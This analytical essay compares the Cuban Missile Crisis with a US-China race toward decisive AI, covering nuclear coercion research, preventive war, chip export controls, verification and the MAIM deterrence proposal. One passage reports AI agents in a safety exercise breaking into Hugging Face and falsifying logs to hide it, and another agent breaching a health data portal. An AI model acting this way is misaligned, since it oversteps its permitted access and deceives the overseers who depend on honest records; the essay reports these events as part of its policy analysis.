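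Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann reached a very different conclusion in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, published in the same issue. They studied more than 200 compellent threats backed by military force between 1918 and 2001, and found that threats by nuclear-armed states were no more likely to succeed than threats by other states. They argue that nuclear weapons are of little use for seizing whatever is in dispute, and that a state that used them would suffer serious consequences.

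They extended this work in a 2017 book. Preble and Ruiz (2026), in the Stimson Center report *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, cite the book's finding that states with a nuclear monopoly over their opponents succeeded in 16 per cent of coercive attempts, compared with 33 per cent for states without nuclear weapons. This does not prove that nuclear weapons make threats less effective, because nuclear states may make harder demands and some of their opponents may give in before being threatened.

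| | Kroenig | Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) |
|---|---|---|
| What they studied | Crises between nuclear-armed states | Threats demanding that another state change its behaviour |
| Sample | 52 observations from 26 pairs of opponents | More than 200 threats |
| Main comparison | Larger arsenal against smaller | Nuclear weapons against none |
| Result | The state with the larger arsenal wins more often | Nuclear weapons make no clear difference |

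Both results can be true. Nuclear weapons might do little for a state threatening a non-nuclear opponent, even if a larger arsenal helps in a crisis between two nuclear powers. The studies also measure different kinds of success. A state can win a crisis through deterrence, whereas Sechser and Fuhrmann looked only at compellence. Getting the missiles out of Cuba was compellence between two nuclear powers, so it is relevant to both studies.

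Kroenig's finding has not held up well under re-analysis. Higgins and colleagues, in *Survivability Not Superiority*, call it "extremely unrobust" because it changes with reasonable decisions about how to classify the cases and which statistical model to use. They also think Kroenig greatly understated his uncertainty. Each of the 26 pairs of opponents is nearly 4 per cent of the sample, so reclassifying a few could substantially change the result.

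Who won a nuclear crisis is often debatable. The Cuban crisis usually counts as an American victory, although Khrushchev also won concessions. The 1969 border conflict between China and the Soviet Union is no easier to classify. Preble and Ruiz describe how Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards that March, although China had a far smaller nuclear arsenal. Moscow then hinted widely that it might attack China's nuclear sites, and China agreed to talks later that year. The Soviet nuclear lead did not prevent the ambush, but it may have helped persuade China to negotiate.

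Bell and Macdonald (2019), in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises*, argue that nuclear crises work in different ways, so results unsurprisingly depend on which ones a study includes and how it classifies them. Similarly, according to a Stimson Center commentary, conclusions about nuclear superiority "rest or fall on just a few key cases", which do not include the Congo or Angola. Cuba is surely one of them, and statistics can't settle what happened there if the statistical result depends on how one interprets Cuba.

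Preble and Ruiz reject the search for general laws because every crisis has its own personalities and accidents. But they make a general claim themselves when they use four crises to argue that nuclear superiority does not help states compel their opponents.

### Why Kennedy feared a few surviving missiles

A small number of Soviet missiles frightened Kennedy, which is hard to explain if American superiority gave him an advantage. He told McNamara after the crisis that the missiles in Cuba alone "would have been a substantial deterrent to me". Preble and Ruiz rely heavily on this remark to argue that Kennedy experienced American superiority as a trap rather than a source of leverage. They also quote the historian Campbell Craig's judgement that in the last days of the crisis the larger arsenal "mattered nothing to JFK".

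Kennedy had been thinking about this since at least July 1961, when military and intelligence officials briefed him on nuclear war. According to notes by a military aide to Lyndon Johnson, published in The American Prospect, Kennedy asked whether anyone had assessed the damage a pre-emptive attack would do to the Soviet Union, and what would happen if the United States attacked in the winter of 1962. Allen Dulles, the CIA director, replied that such an attack would be much less effective because considerably fewer missiles would be available than a year later. "And we call ourselves the human race," Kennedy remarked to Rusk as they left a briefing, probably this one.

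The American Prospect infers that the officials had presented plans for an American first strike in late 1963. The notes mention "a surprise attack in late 1963" but don't identify the attacker, and Kennedy would hardly have needed to ask his first question if the briefing had already answered it. Still, fifteen months before the crisis, he had asked what an American attack could achieve, and the briefing had appalled him.

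Kroenig's theory is consistent with Kennedy being frightened, because it requires only that Khrushchev was more frightened. In the example above, the side that can tolerate a 10 per cent risk might be terrified at 8 per cent and still outlast an opponent whose limit is 5 per cent. The quarantine and the nuclear alert also show that Kennedy was willing to run considerable risks.

This defence makes the theory hard to test, because no amount of fear in Washington would count against it. It also assumes that leaders distinguish between a terrible war and a worse one. Charles Glaser, whom Preble and Ruiz quote, argues that once tens of nuclear weapons have hit major cities, further differences in the size of the attack are likely to be "illusory". If both sides in the example expected to lose 200 in a war, both would give way at 5 per cent, and the difference in their arsenals would help neither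 side.

Governments have not always acted as if they agreed with Glaser. *Hope Springs Eternal* (Milne 2017) finds that throughout the Cold War neither superpower fully accepted that each would always be able to devastate the other. Both kept trying to escape this mutual vulnerability with new weapons or strategies. These efforts show that officials hoped for a useful advantage, but not that they ever had one in a crisis.

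Sechser objects that if everyone knows the nuclear balance and the balance decides who wins, the weaker side should concede before a crisis begins. Yet Khrushchev knew he was behind when he sent the missiles. A defender of Kroenig could answer that Khrushchev expected to avoid a contest by finishing the sites in secret, and that he retreated when one began.

Preble and Ruiz are persuasive about Kennedy but say much less about Khrushchev, whose retreat is the main thing to explain. They also dismiss Rusk's boast that the Soviets had "blinked," partly by claiming that he did not know about the Jupiter deal, although Rusk had suggested the secret assurance himself.

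American conventional superiority more simply explains how two frightened leaders reached an unequal settlement. Kennedy could stop ships or bomb the missile sites without using nuclear weapons. Khrushchev could not have defended Cuba for long without using them, though he could have retaliated elsewhere, such as in Berlin. He was therefore closer to having to choose between retreat and nuclear war. To put him in that position, the Americans needed to be able to retaliate against a nuclear attack, but not to have several times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union. The American nuclear lead may have made Khrushchev more cautious, though the Soviet records released so far do not show that he would have held out without it. Kennedy could not be sure that Khrushchev would retreat, which gave him a good reason to offer to remove the Jupiters.

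## Whether a rival's approach to decisive AI would be seen as intolerable

Rendall and colleagues think the United States or China might run a risk like Kennedy's before letting the other gain decisive AI. Their comparison with Cuba depends on four claims:

1. Decisive AI would threaten a rival more than the missiles in Cuba threatened the United States.
2. The rival would see it coming.
3. Its leaders would judge the shift in power unacceptable.
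4. They would then risk war to stop it.

All four have to be true, so strong evidence for one can't make up for weak evidence for another. Rendall and colleagues caution that AI far more capable than people is still theoretical, that leaders with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction, and that an attack might not end the rival's programme. They think leaders would be most likely to risk an attack if the rival's best systems were evidently in an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

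### Whether AI could disarm a nuclear power

On the likelier reading of Garthoff's estimate, the missiles in Cuba would have reduced the share of American weapons surviving a Soviet attack from about 21 per cent to 15 per cent. People who fear decisive AI imagine that share falling to zero. According to Rodriguez, theorists think AI might do this by finding and destroying every weapon, disabling the networks that carry a government's orders, or improving missile defences. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* quotes a comparison between a country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at almost everything, and the Spanish conquerors of the Aztecs. The Foundation for American Innovation's commentary *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that a lead in AI could be dangerous even between nuclear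 powers.

James Fearon, whose theory of preventive war explains why a declining state might fight, doubts that AI would cause such a decline. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, he argues that to do so, AI would have to enable a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defence, and he expects neither.

A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at about the same time. Thousands of things would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole plan in advance. Suppose the plan had 1,000 essential steps, each with an independent 99.9 per cent chance of working. There would be only a 37 per cent chance that all of them worked. In the first-strike formula, with no other costs, an attack with those odds is worthwhile only if the prize is worth at least 1.7 times the damage from retaliation. The numbers are invented, and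 Fearon thinks a real attacker could not calculate the odds reliably because there would be no test data. A president would therefore have little reason to believe an AI that predicted a 99 per cent chance of success.

The defender could also make the task harder by building decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, and choosing its moves by something like a coin toss, which a computer would lack the information to predict. A cyberattack on those command systems would probably work only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons. Missile defence could also be bypassed, since a country that could no longer rely on missiles could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its opponent's territory or release them from underwater drones near ports.

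Fearon admits that his argument would fail if AI could control people's minds. It also applies only to countries that protect their weapons well, and he accepts that AI might weaken a country's existing force. That country would then have to change how it deployed its weapons, which could be expensive and dangerous.

Rendall and colleagues raise a more basic doubt, suggesting that people speculating about whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon answers this kind of objection by arguing that if we may imagine any capability the laws of physics allow, there are endless threats and no way to plan for them. The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to be certain that Fearon is right, but it is not evidence that a government's weapons are about to become useless.

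Fearon also doubts that a country could gain a decisive advantage by growing much richer without disarming anyone, at least if the aim is conquest. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make an American invasion very unlikely. He compares a war between non-nuclear powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less, whereas a confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk.

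But a government may fear losses well short of conquest. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, asks whether China would expect to be "near-totally disempowered" if only the United States had superintelligence, meaning that either the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect this, though he lists nuclear deterrence as the main reason for doubt. China could keep a working nuclear force and still lose much of its influence abroad. Kennedy similarly feared losing a dispute over Berlin, rather than a Soviet invasion of America.

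The first claim also requires little, because the missiles in Cuba would probably have improved the Soviet position substantially for only two or three years. An AI system that gave one country a moderate but lasting advantage could be worse for its rival than the missiles were for the United States. The first claim could therefore be true even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence will survive. But a threat somewhat worse than the one in Cuba might be far from decisive.

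### What a rival could see

Kennedy's analysts could count the launchers in a photograph, identify the type of missile and estimate when the launchers would be ready. As Rendall and colleagues point out, AI is much harder to count, and existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. A satellite photograph of a data centre does not show what the computers inside are doing.

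Laboratories can measure how much of their research is done by AI systems. This share is probably the most relevant evidence of an intelligence explosion, but each laboratory decides what counts, and a foreign government can't easily check the result. A company might overstate the share to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation.

Benchmarks, standard sets of test problems, are easier to compare. They stop being useful when the best systems solve nearly every problem, because two systems that both score 98 per cent may differ greatly on harder work.

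The size of a country's lead is also hard to interpret. Delaney argues that the gap between the two countries matters more than when either reaches superintelligence. China would probably be safe if its systems always remained nearly as good as America's. But a lead of a few months could disappear if the other side copied or stole the leader's models, or grow quickly if AI began doing most of the research.

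Delaney is still fairly optimistic that China would notice an American breakthrough, because China has capable intelligence services, American laboratories probably can't keep them out, and he expects the change to take months or years. But he notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might be watching for the wrong signs. He also thinks it is much easier to find out what a rival has built than to predict what it will be able to do. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, doubts that intelligence about AI progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war.

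The evidence about a rival's AI seems closer to what Americans had during the missile gap than to what Kennedy had in October 1962. Satellite photographs eventually corrected the inflated estimates of Soviet ICBMs. Without similar evidence about AI, agencies may again guess in line with their own interests. Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, thinks a long period of such uncertainty would be more dangerous than the arrival of very capable AI. She suggests that a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage objects in his chapter that companies and governments in a race neglect safety.

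False alarms matter most when the real event is rare. Suppose a government thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its rival has begun an intelligence explosion, and its analysts would detect a real one 80 per cent of the time. If they would also raise the alarm in 10 per cent of cases where nothing had happened, the chance that an alarm is real is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 30 per cent

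If they raised a false alarm only once in a thousand cases, the answer would be about 98 per cent. These numbers are also invented. Clear photographs of launchers are plausibly more like the second case, and evidence about AI is plausibly more like the first.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the American war with Iran, a mistaken report nearly led the US military to board a Chinese ship. The report described the ship as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme through the Middle East (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, CNN). According to *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, Ynetnews' summary of their account, armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found that a chatbot had misidentified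 the cargo.

An analyst at Special Operations Command gave the chatbot information from the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public sources with secret intercepted communications and reached the wrong conclusion. As Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* explains, the analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and military officials treated it as one.

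CNN relied on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Its reporters could not establish what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the report "almost started a war", but that is a guess about how China would have reacted. A boarding need not lead to fighting. The search of the *Marucla* in 1962 did not, but that ship was not Soviet.

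Reports about a rival's AI could contain mistakes like the one about the ship's cargo. A chatbot could combine scattered clues into a confident claim that a foreign laboratory had made a breakthrough, and the familiar format could hide how weak the evidence was. That claim would be harder to correct than one about cargo, which sailors can check by opening a container, because no simple inspection would show whether an AI system had begun to improve itself. Officials also told CNN that the government has no single standard for checking information produced by AI.

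In this case officials caught the error, but only shortly before the planned boarding. Kennedy had six days between learning of the missiles and announcing his response, which gave his analysts time to study more photographs.

### Red lines and official statements

A government that wanted to warn a rival about AI, as Kennedy warned Khrushchev about missiles in Cuba, would have to say what it would not accept. Delaney thinks this is difficult because no single event makes an AI project intolerably dangerous. Even an AI's self-improvement could begin gradually. A leading country could add computers and train larger systems in small steps, none of which seemed worth going to war over.

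He also replies that a vague warning can deter. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they are probably more careful because it might. He adds that a worried government could begin with small countermeasures, which would show its rival where the limit was before either side did anything drastic.

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to launch nuclear weapons (Shanahan 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). The agreement does not restrict how capable an AI system either country may build.

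Official statements about developing AI have been more competitive, especially from the United States. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most mental work. Rendall and colleagues quote President Donald Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States will stay ahead of China. NIPP, an American think tank, says Washington describes the race as economic and technological. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, responded with a plan for global AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

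A rival could not learn from any of these statements which advance in AI would bring a military response. Trump's slogan could alarm Chinese leaders if they took it as a plan to dominate them, but politicians often talk about winning to please voters at home. Li's proposal is also weak evidence of what China would tolerate, since a government that was falling behind might favour international rules whether or not it was prepared to fight.

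### Why leaders might disagree with their experts

Kennedy wanted the missiles out of Cuba even though McNamara thought they made no difference to the strategic balance. A Chinese or American leader could also find a rival's AI intolerable, even if every adviser agreed with Fearon about nuclear deterrence. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI will affect stability more than its actual pace of progress.

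Some of Kennedy's reasons could easily apply to AI. He feared that "more and more" missiles would follow the first ones, and a leader might fear the same of AI systems that help build their successors. He also worried that the missiles would make the Soviet Union look like America's equal. Similarly, a government that announced it had superintelligence might gain influence before anyone knew what the system could do. Secrecy would probably matter too, since a hidden project would look more threatening than an announced one.

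Kennedy's public warning, which he came to regret, has a less obvious parallel in AI. A public red line on AI might prevent a misunderstanding, but it could also oblige a government to act over something it would otherwise have accepted.

It is plausible that leaders would see a rival's approach to decisive AI as intolerable, but a leader who calls it that may still decide to live with it. Washington accepted the Chinese bomb, and Khrushchev accepted the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, though they disliked them.

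### When leaders would risk war

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios in which AGI might lead to a preventive war and judged the probability low in absolute terms. A later version for RAND, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four things they think matter most in issue 430 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (Clark 2025). The table applies their list to Cuba and to a rival close to decisive AI.

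| What matters | Cuba in 1962 | A rival close to decisive AI |
|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | Modest, and probably short-lived | Possibly enormous and lasting, but very uncertain |
| Whether preventive action would work | Planners expected an air strike to destroy 90 per cent of the missiles | Disputed |
| What it would cost | Possibly a nuclear war | Possibly a nuclear war |
| Whether conflict seems inevitable anyway | Kennedy expected a confrontation over Berlin | Could depend on relations over Taiwan |

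According to Burdette and Demelash, the danger is greatest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and if they think the change will be fast and the first country to adopt AGI will keep its lead. If AI instead spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that falls behind has time to catch up. Mueller expects the spread to take more than a few years even after AGI arrives.

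Larger stakes raise the risk of war a state will accept, while weaker evidence lowers it. In the earlier worked example, a state expected its share of a disputed prize to fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and could accept up to a 6 per cent risk of war to prevent this. If decisive AI would leave it with nothing in the second period, the limit rises to 16 per cent. But if there is only a 30 per cent chance that the alarm is real, the limit drops to just under 5 per cent, slightly lower than in the original case even though the feared loss is much greater.

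This calculation assumes that leaders take account of their uncertainty, but they might not, especially if they believed they had little time. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants played out how the US government should respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. People in an exercise do not have to live with the consequences, but officials in a real crisis might feel the same pressure.

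Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence assumes that it would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally to survive. On the same assumptions, the rival has a strong reason to fight before it loses. An American official who expects AI to be decisive therefore can't safely expect China to stand by. An official who agrees with Fearon has less reason to fear a Chinese attack, but also less reason to race.

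Delaney's estimates sound more alarming than those of Burdette and Demelash. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose its power and, if it did, about a 60 per cent chance that it would act and delay American AI by at least six months. Together, these give a 42 per cent chance of such a delay. But his estimate includes cyberattacks and covert sabotage, and he thinks China is much less likely to use missiles. He could be right about interference even if Burdette and Demelash are right that war is unlikely.

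These sources disagree more clearly about who is likely to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) and Delaney mostly imagine rivals acting to stop a country from gaining sole control of superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash think a preventive attack is more likely from a country that already has a monopoly on AGI and wants to keep it. Such a country would know from experience what the technology could do, and it might feel better protected against retaliation.

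The Cuban crisis fits the second picture better, although the United States had a lead in nuclear weapons rather than a monopoly. As the stronger country, it threatened force to stop a weaker one from narrowing the gap. The closest parallel to a country that is behind in AI is the Soviet Union, which tried to catch up cheaply and in secret instead of attacking the leader.

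## Where the comparison with Cuba fails for stopping an AI project

If the American or Chinese government decided that it could not tolerate its rival's AI project, its leader would have far fewer advantages than Kennedy had when he made the same decision about the missiles in Cuba in 1962. Those missiles were on an island that American forces could surround. More could arrive only by sea, and Khrushchev could ship home the ones already there. Kennedy also had missiles of his own to give up in exchange, and the Soviet government controlled its weapons, if imperfectly.

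### Data centres in the rival's own country

Developers train an advanced AI model by running many thousands of specialised chips in data centres, often for months. This produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the model. American and Chinese companies do most of this work in their own countries, so bombing a rival's AI project would mean bombing the territory of a nuclear power.

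Kennedy feared that an air strike on Cuba could lead to nuclear war, even though it would not have hit Soviet territory. He also had overwhelming forces around Cuba, and neither the United States nor China has such forces around the other. Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A smaller attack might be enough if the rival trained its best models at only a few sites, but the rival could then move the work elsewhere.

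Washington decided against bombing China's nuclear sites in 1964, before China could strike back at American cities. Now it can.

Some data centres are in a position more like Cuba's. Chinese companies rent computing power from firms in third countries, such as Megaspeed in Singapore. The United States can pressure these firms without touching Chinese territory, because they depend on American chips.

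### Chip controls as a counterpart to the quarantine

American export controls on AI chips resemble the quarantine because they limit what a rival can add without taking away what it already has. In late 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could buy was the H200, a second-tier model, and each sale needed a licence.

The controls were fairly loose for the first months of the year. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). The two chipmakers had applied to sell more than 3.4 million. It is unclear how many of the approved chips reached China, and Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s there.

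Washington tightened the controls on 19 November, when a rule on remote access took effect. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. An H200 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

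Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which had yet to pass. The bills would restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and require tags showing which country an exported chip goes to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said two weeks earlier that no further restrictions on the older Nvidia chips were needed.

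The remote-access rule reaches further than Kennedy's warships could in one respect, because the owner of a foreign data centre needs American permission to serve large Chinese customers with chips it already has. The rule does not cover chips inside China or models that Chinese companies have already trained. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the same rule also abolished an export control on the weights of advanced models. That control was part of a Biden administration rule that the government had already said it would not enforce.

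Chip controls also put a different kind of pressure on a rival than Kennedy's quarantine did. They are more like the fuel ban he held in reserve, because a country that cannot expand its computing power may fall further behind each year. But they also give that country a reason to make its own chips, whereas Cuba could not build its own missiles. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s while trying to make their own chips, and that they were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

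Kennedy tied the end of the quarantine to the removal of the missiles, but the United States has not named any change to China's AI projects that would end the chip controls. For now the controls are a way to keep a lead. To use them to stop a project, the United States would have to attach a demand. China has no comparable control over the supply of advanced chips to American companies.

### What inspectors could count

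The Americans counted 42 missiles leaving Cuba on the decks of Soviet ships. Inspectors could not confirm the removal of an AI model this way, because its weights are a computer file and a government could delete one copy in front of them while keeping another. The model's engineers would also still know how they had built it, as Soviet engineers did with their missiles. Khrushchev told the Presidium that he could send missiles to Cuba again, but he would have had to ship them past the US Navy. A laboratory could restore a hidden copy of a model without moving anything across a border.

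The rival might also already have a copy of the model. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. A reader commenting on the essay suggests counting theft as a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two countries. Theft would also be much less likely than an air strike to start a war.

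Inspectors would have a better chance of finding the equipment needed to build the next model. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out that frontier projects use billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that are too large and too hot to put underground easily. Two governments could declare their large data centres, limit the number of chips in each and let inspectors visit. Devices that report a chip's location could help show whether anyone had moved it. The location tags that Congress is considering are a step towards this, although their purpose is to catch smugglers.

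Inspectors would find it much harder to verify what the chips were computing, whether engineers had found a more efficient method, or whether a company had really deleted a model. Their count of the chips would also be imperfect. One per cent of the chips that Washington approved for Chinese buyers is about 8,800, more than eleven times the threshold in the remote-access rule. The largest laboratories use far more than that, so inspectors could lose track of several thousand chips and still notice the biggest projects. That is reassuring only as long as dangerous systems require projects of that size, and Wildeford and Delaney warn that developers may learn to spread training across many smaller sites.

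In 1962 the Americans had no inspectors in Cuba and confirmed the missiles' removal by watching the ships. If China or the United States refused to admit inspectors, its rival would have to rely on satellites and spies, which reveal much less about AI than they did about missiles.

### What could play the part of the Jupiters

The Jupiter missiles were a convenient concession because Kennedy could give them up without much weakening the American nuclear force, Khrushchev could confirm that they were gone, and the two governments could keep the arrangement secret.

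Chips and minerals are the obvious things to trade today. China had suspended a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and the suspension was due to expire in late November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China's Commerce Ministry also threatened countermeasures against the remote-access rule. A deal in which China supplied minerals and the United States relaxed its chip controls would suit a trade dispute, but the chips would help to build the Chinese AI project that the United States wanted to stop. The American concession in the Cuban crisis, withdrawing the Jupiter missiles, did not add to the missiles in Cuba.

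China could offer to keep exporting minerals such as gallium if the United States stopped its project, but an American president who believed that the project would bring a decisive strategic advantage would want much more in return.

A closer match would be for both governments to limit the same thing, such as their largest training runs. Khrushchev's wish for equal treatment suggests that a rival might accept this more readily than a one-sided demand. But the leading country would give up more than Kennedy did. Wildeford and Delaney also expect critics to portray any American concession made under threat as surrender to blackmail. Kennedy avoided this charge by keeping the trade secret, but a president could not easily hide an order to several private companies to stop training their best models.

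### Private companies and unauthorised agents

Kennedy and Khrushchev bargained over weapons their own armed forces controlled. Private companies build the leading American AI systems, so a president who promised restraint would have to make those companies comply. Even to warn each other about accidents, the American and Chinese governments would need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, according to Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

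AI systems themselves have also acted without permission. In 2026 nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents ran on OpenAI's models and were supposed to be taking part in a safety exercise. They falsified logs to try to hide what they had done. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

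These incidents partly resemble the shooting down of the U-2 over Cuba, which Soviet officers ordered without asking Moscow. But the officers belonged to a chain of command, and a superior could tell them not to do it again. A company that has lost control of its agents may need time even to find out what they have done. If such agents broke into a Chinese data centre, officials in Beijing would have to decide whether the break-in was an accident or an American attack. They would be more likely to suspect an attack if they already expected the two countries to sabotage each other's AI projects.

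### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect that if a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert interference with a training run to physical attacks on data centres. Their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the situation in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike.

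In their defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Khoja set out the reasoning in roughly these steps:

1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could probably dominate its rivals, and perhaps disarm them.
2. The rivals could not trust a promise that it would use this power peacefully.
3. AI projects are easy to disrupt, because data centres are exposed, most laboratories have weak security and the supply of chips is fragile.
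4. Rivals will therefore threaten sabotage, and a state that expects it will hold back.

The second step is Fearon's commitment problem. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state might lose control of a superintelligence, which would give even its allies a reason to object. They most want to deter "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people.

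MAIM is more like the air strike that Kennedy did not order than the nuclear standoff it is named after. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that mutual assured destruction works through retaliation, while MAIM works by disabling a project in advance, and they compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme.

Wildeford and Delaney base their main objection on this difference. They list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work and find that AI sabotage clearly fails to meet some of them and may not meet the rest.

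| Nuclear deterrence | Sabotage of AI projects |
|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable red line | AI improves in small steps |
| The victim can see the attack coming | Developers may conceal their progress |
| The victim knows who attacked | AI could disguise the source of an attack |
| Enough weapons survive to retaliate | Nobody knows what would survive an AI-enabled attack |
| Retaliation is very likely to succeed | Developers can rebuild data centres or move the work |
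| Nuclear weapons do not launch themselves | AI might escape its developers' control |
| Both sides understand all this | Governments have not yet adopted the idea |

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, so several of these conditions are irrelevant. A government can fear losing its project without knowing who would sabotage it. They also think red lines can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure might bring a nuclear response, and rivals have not tested exactly where that line is.

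This is a good answer about attribution, but the generals' threat also supports the opposing argument. Wildeford and Delaney cite a 2018 nuclear policy review in which the United States made much the same threat, and they conclude that China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project. If a vague threat of nuclear retaliation protects the American power grid from hackers, it might protect American data centres too. MAIM requires sabotage to be frightening enough to stop a project but not so provocative that fear of the response deters the saboteur.

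Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr, writing for RAND, doubt that the threat would deter a determined rival even if the rival believed it. A government that gives up its project loses the project. If it carries on and suffers sabotage, it also loses the project, so it might as well try. Let s be the chance that sabotage succeeds, G the gain from completing the project, and L whatever sabotage costs beyond the project itself. Leaving aside the money already spent, carrying on is better than stopping if

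(1 − s)G > sL

If L is zero, carrying on is better unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage has an 80 per cent chance of success, L must be more than a quarter of G for stopping to be better. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, similarly argues that an attack would not harm a dedicated rival enough to deter it.

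Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a rival that would carry on whatever the consequences. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow its research. Small acts of sabotage would warn it of worse to come, and if it ignored them, other governments would know what it intended. These consequences do make carrying on less attractive, but much of the reply is about delaying a rival and learning its intentions, which is a more modest aim than deterring it. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that any state would be so determined, and the objection is somewhat weaker without that assumption.

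Abecassis also worries about speed. He argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* that this kind of deterrence works only if there is some level of progress that rivals can detect and interrupt before anyone builds a system smarter than people. He thinks an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks, which would be too short a time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put it at months to years, and that inspections would let governments agree on an earlier red line if necessary. Nobody has observed a recursion, so both sides rely mostly on projections.

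RAND researchers fear that MAIM would make war more likely, because each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and might attack over a false alarm. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, with or without their proposal. That is largely true, but a policy of threatening attacks gives officials a ready plan for responding to an alarm with force. Mazarr adds that a country that reached superintelligence before its rivals struck could then prevent them from striking. If he is right, a government considering sabotage would have reason to act early, when its evidence was weakest.

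### Whether to protect data centres or leave them exposed

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse, conceal and harden its own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes making the American AI industry more resilient, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry.

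This advice conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want projects to stay visible and vulnerable, and would treat heavy protection combined with a refusal to negotiate as evidence of hostile intent. Dispersed and hidden data centres would also be harder for inspectors to find. A government that followed RAND's advice in order to reassure everyone could therefore frighten a rival that thought in terms of MAIM.

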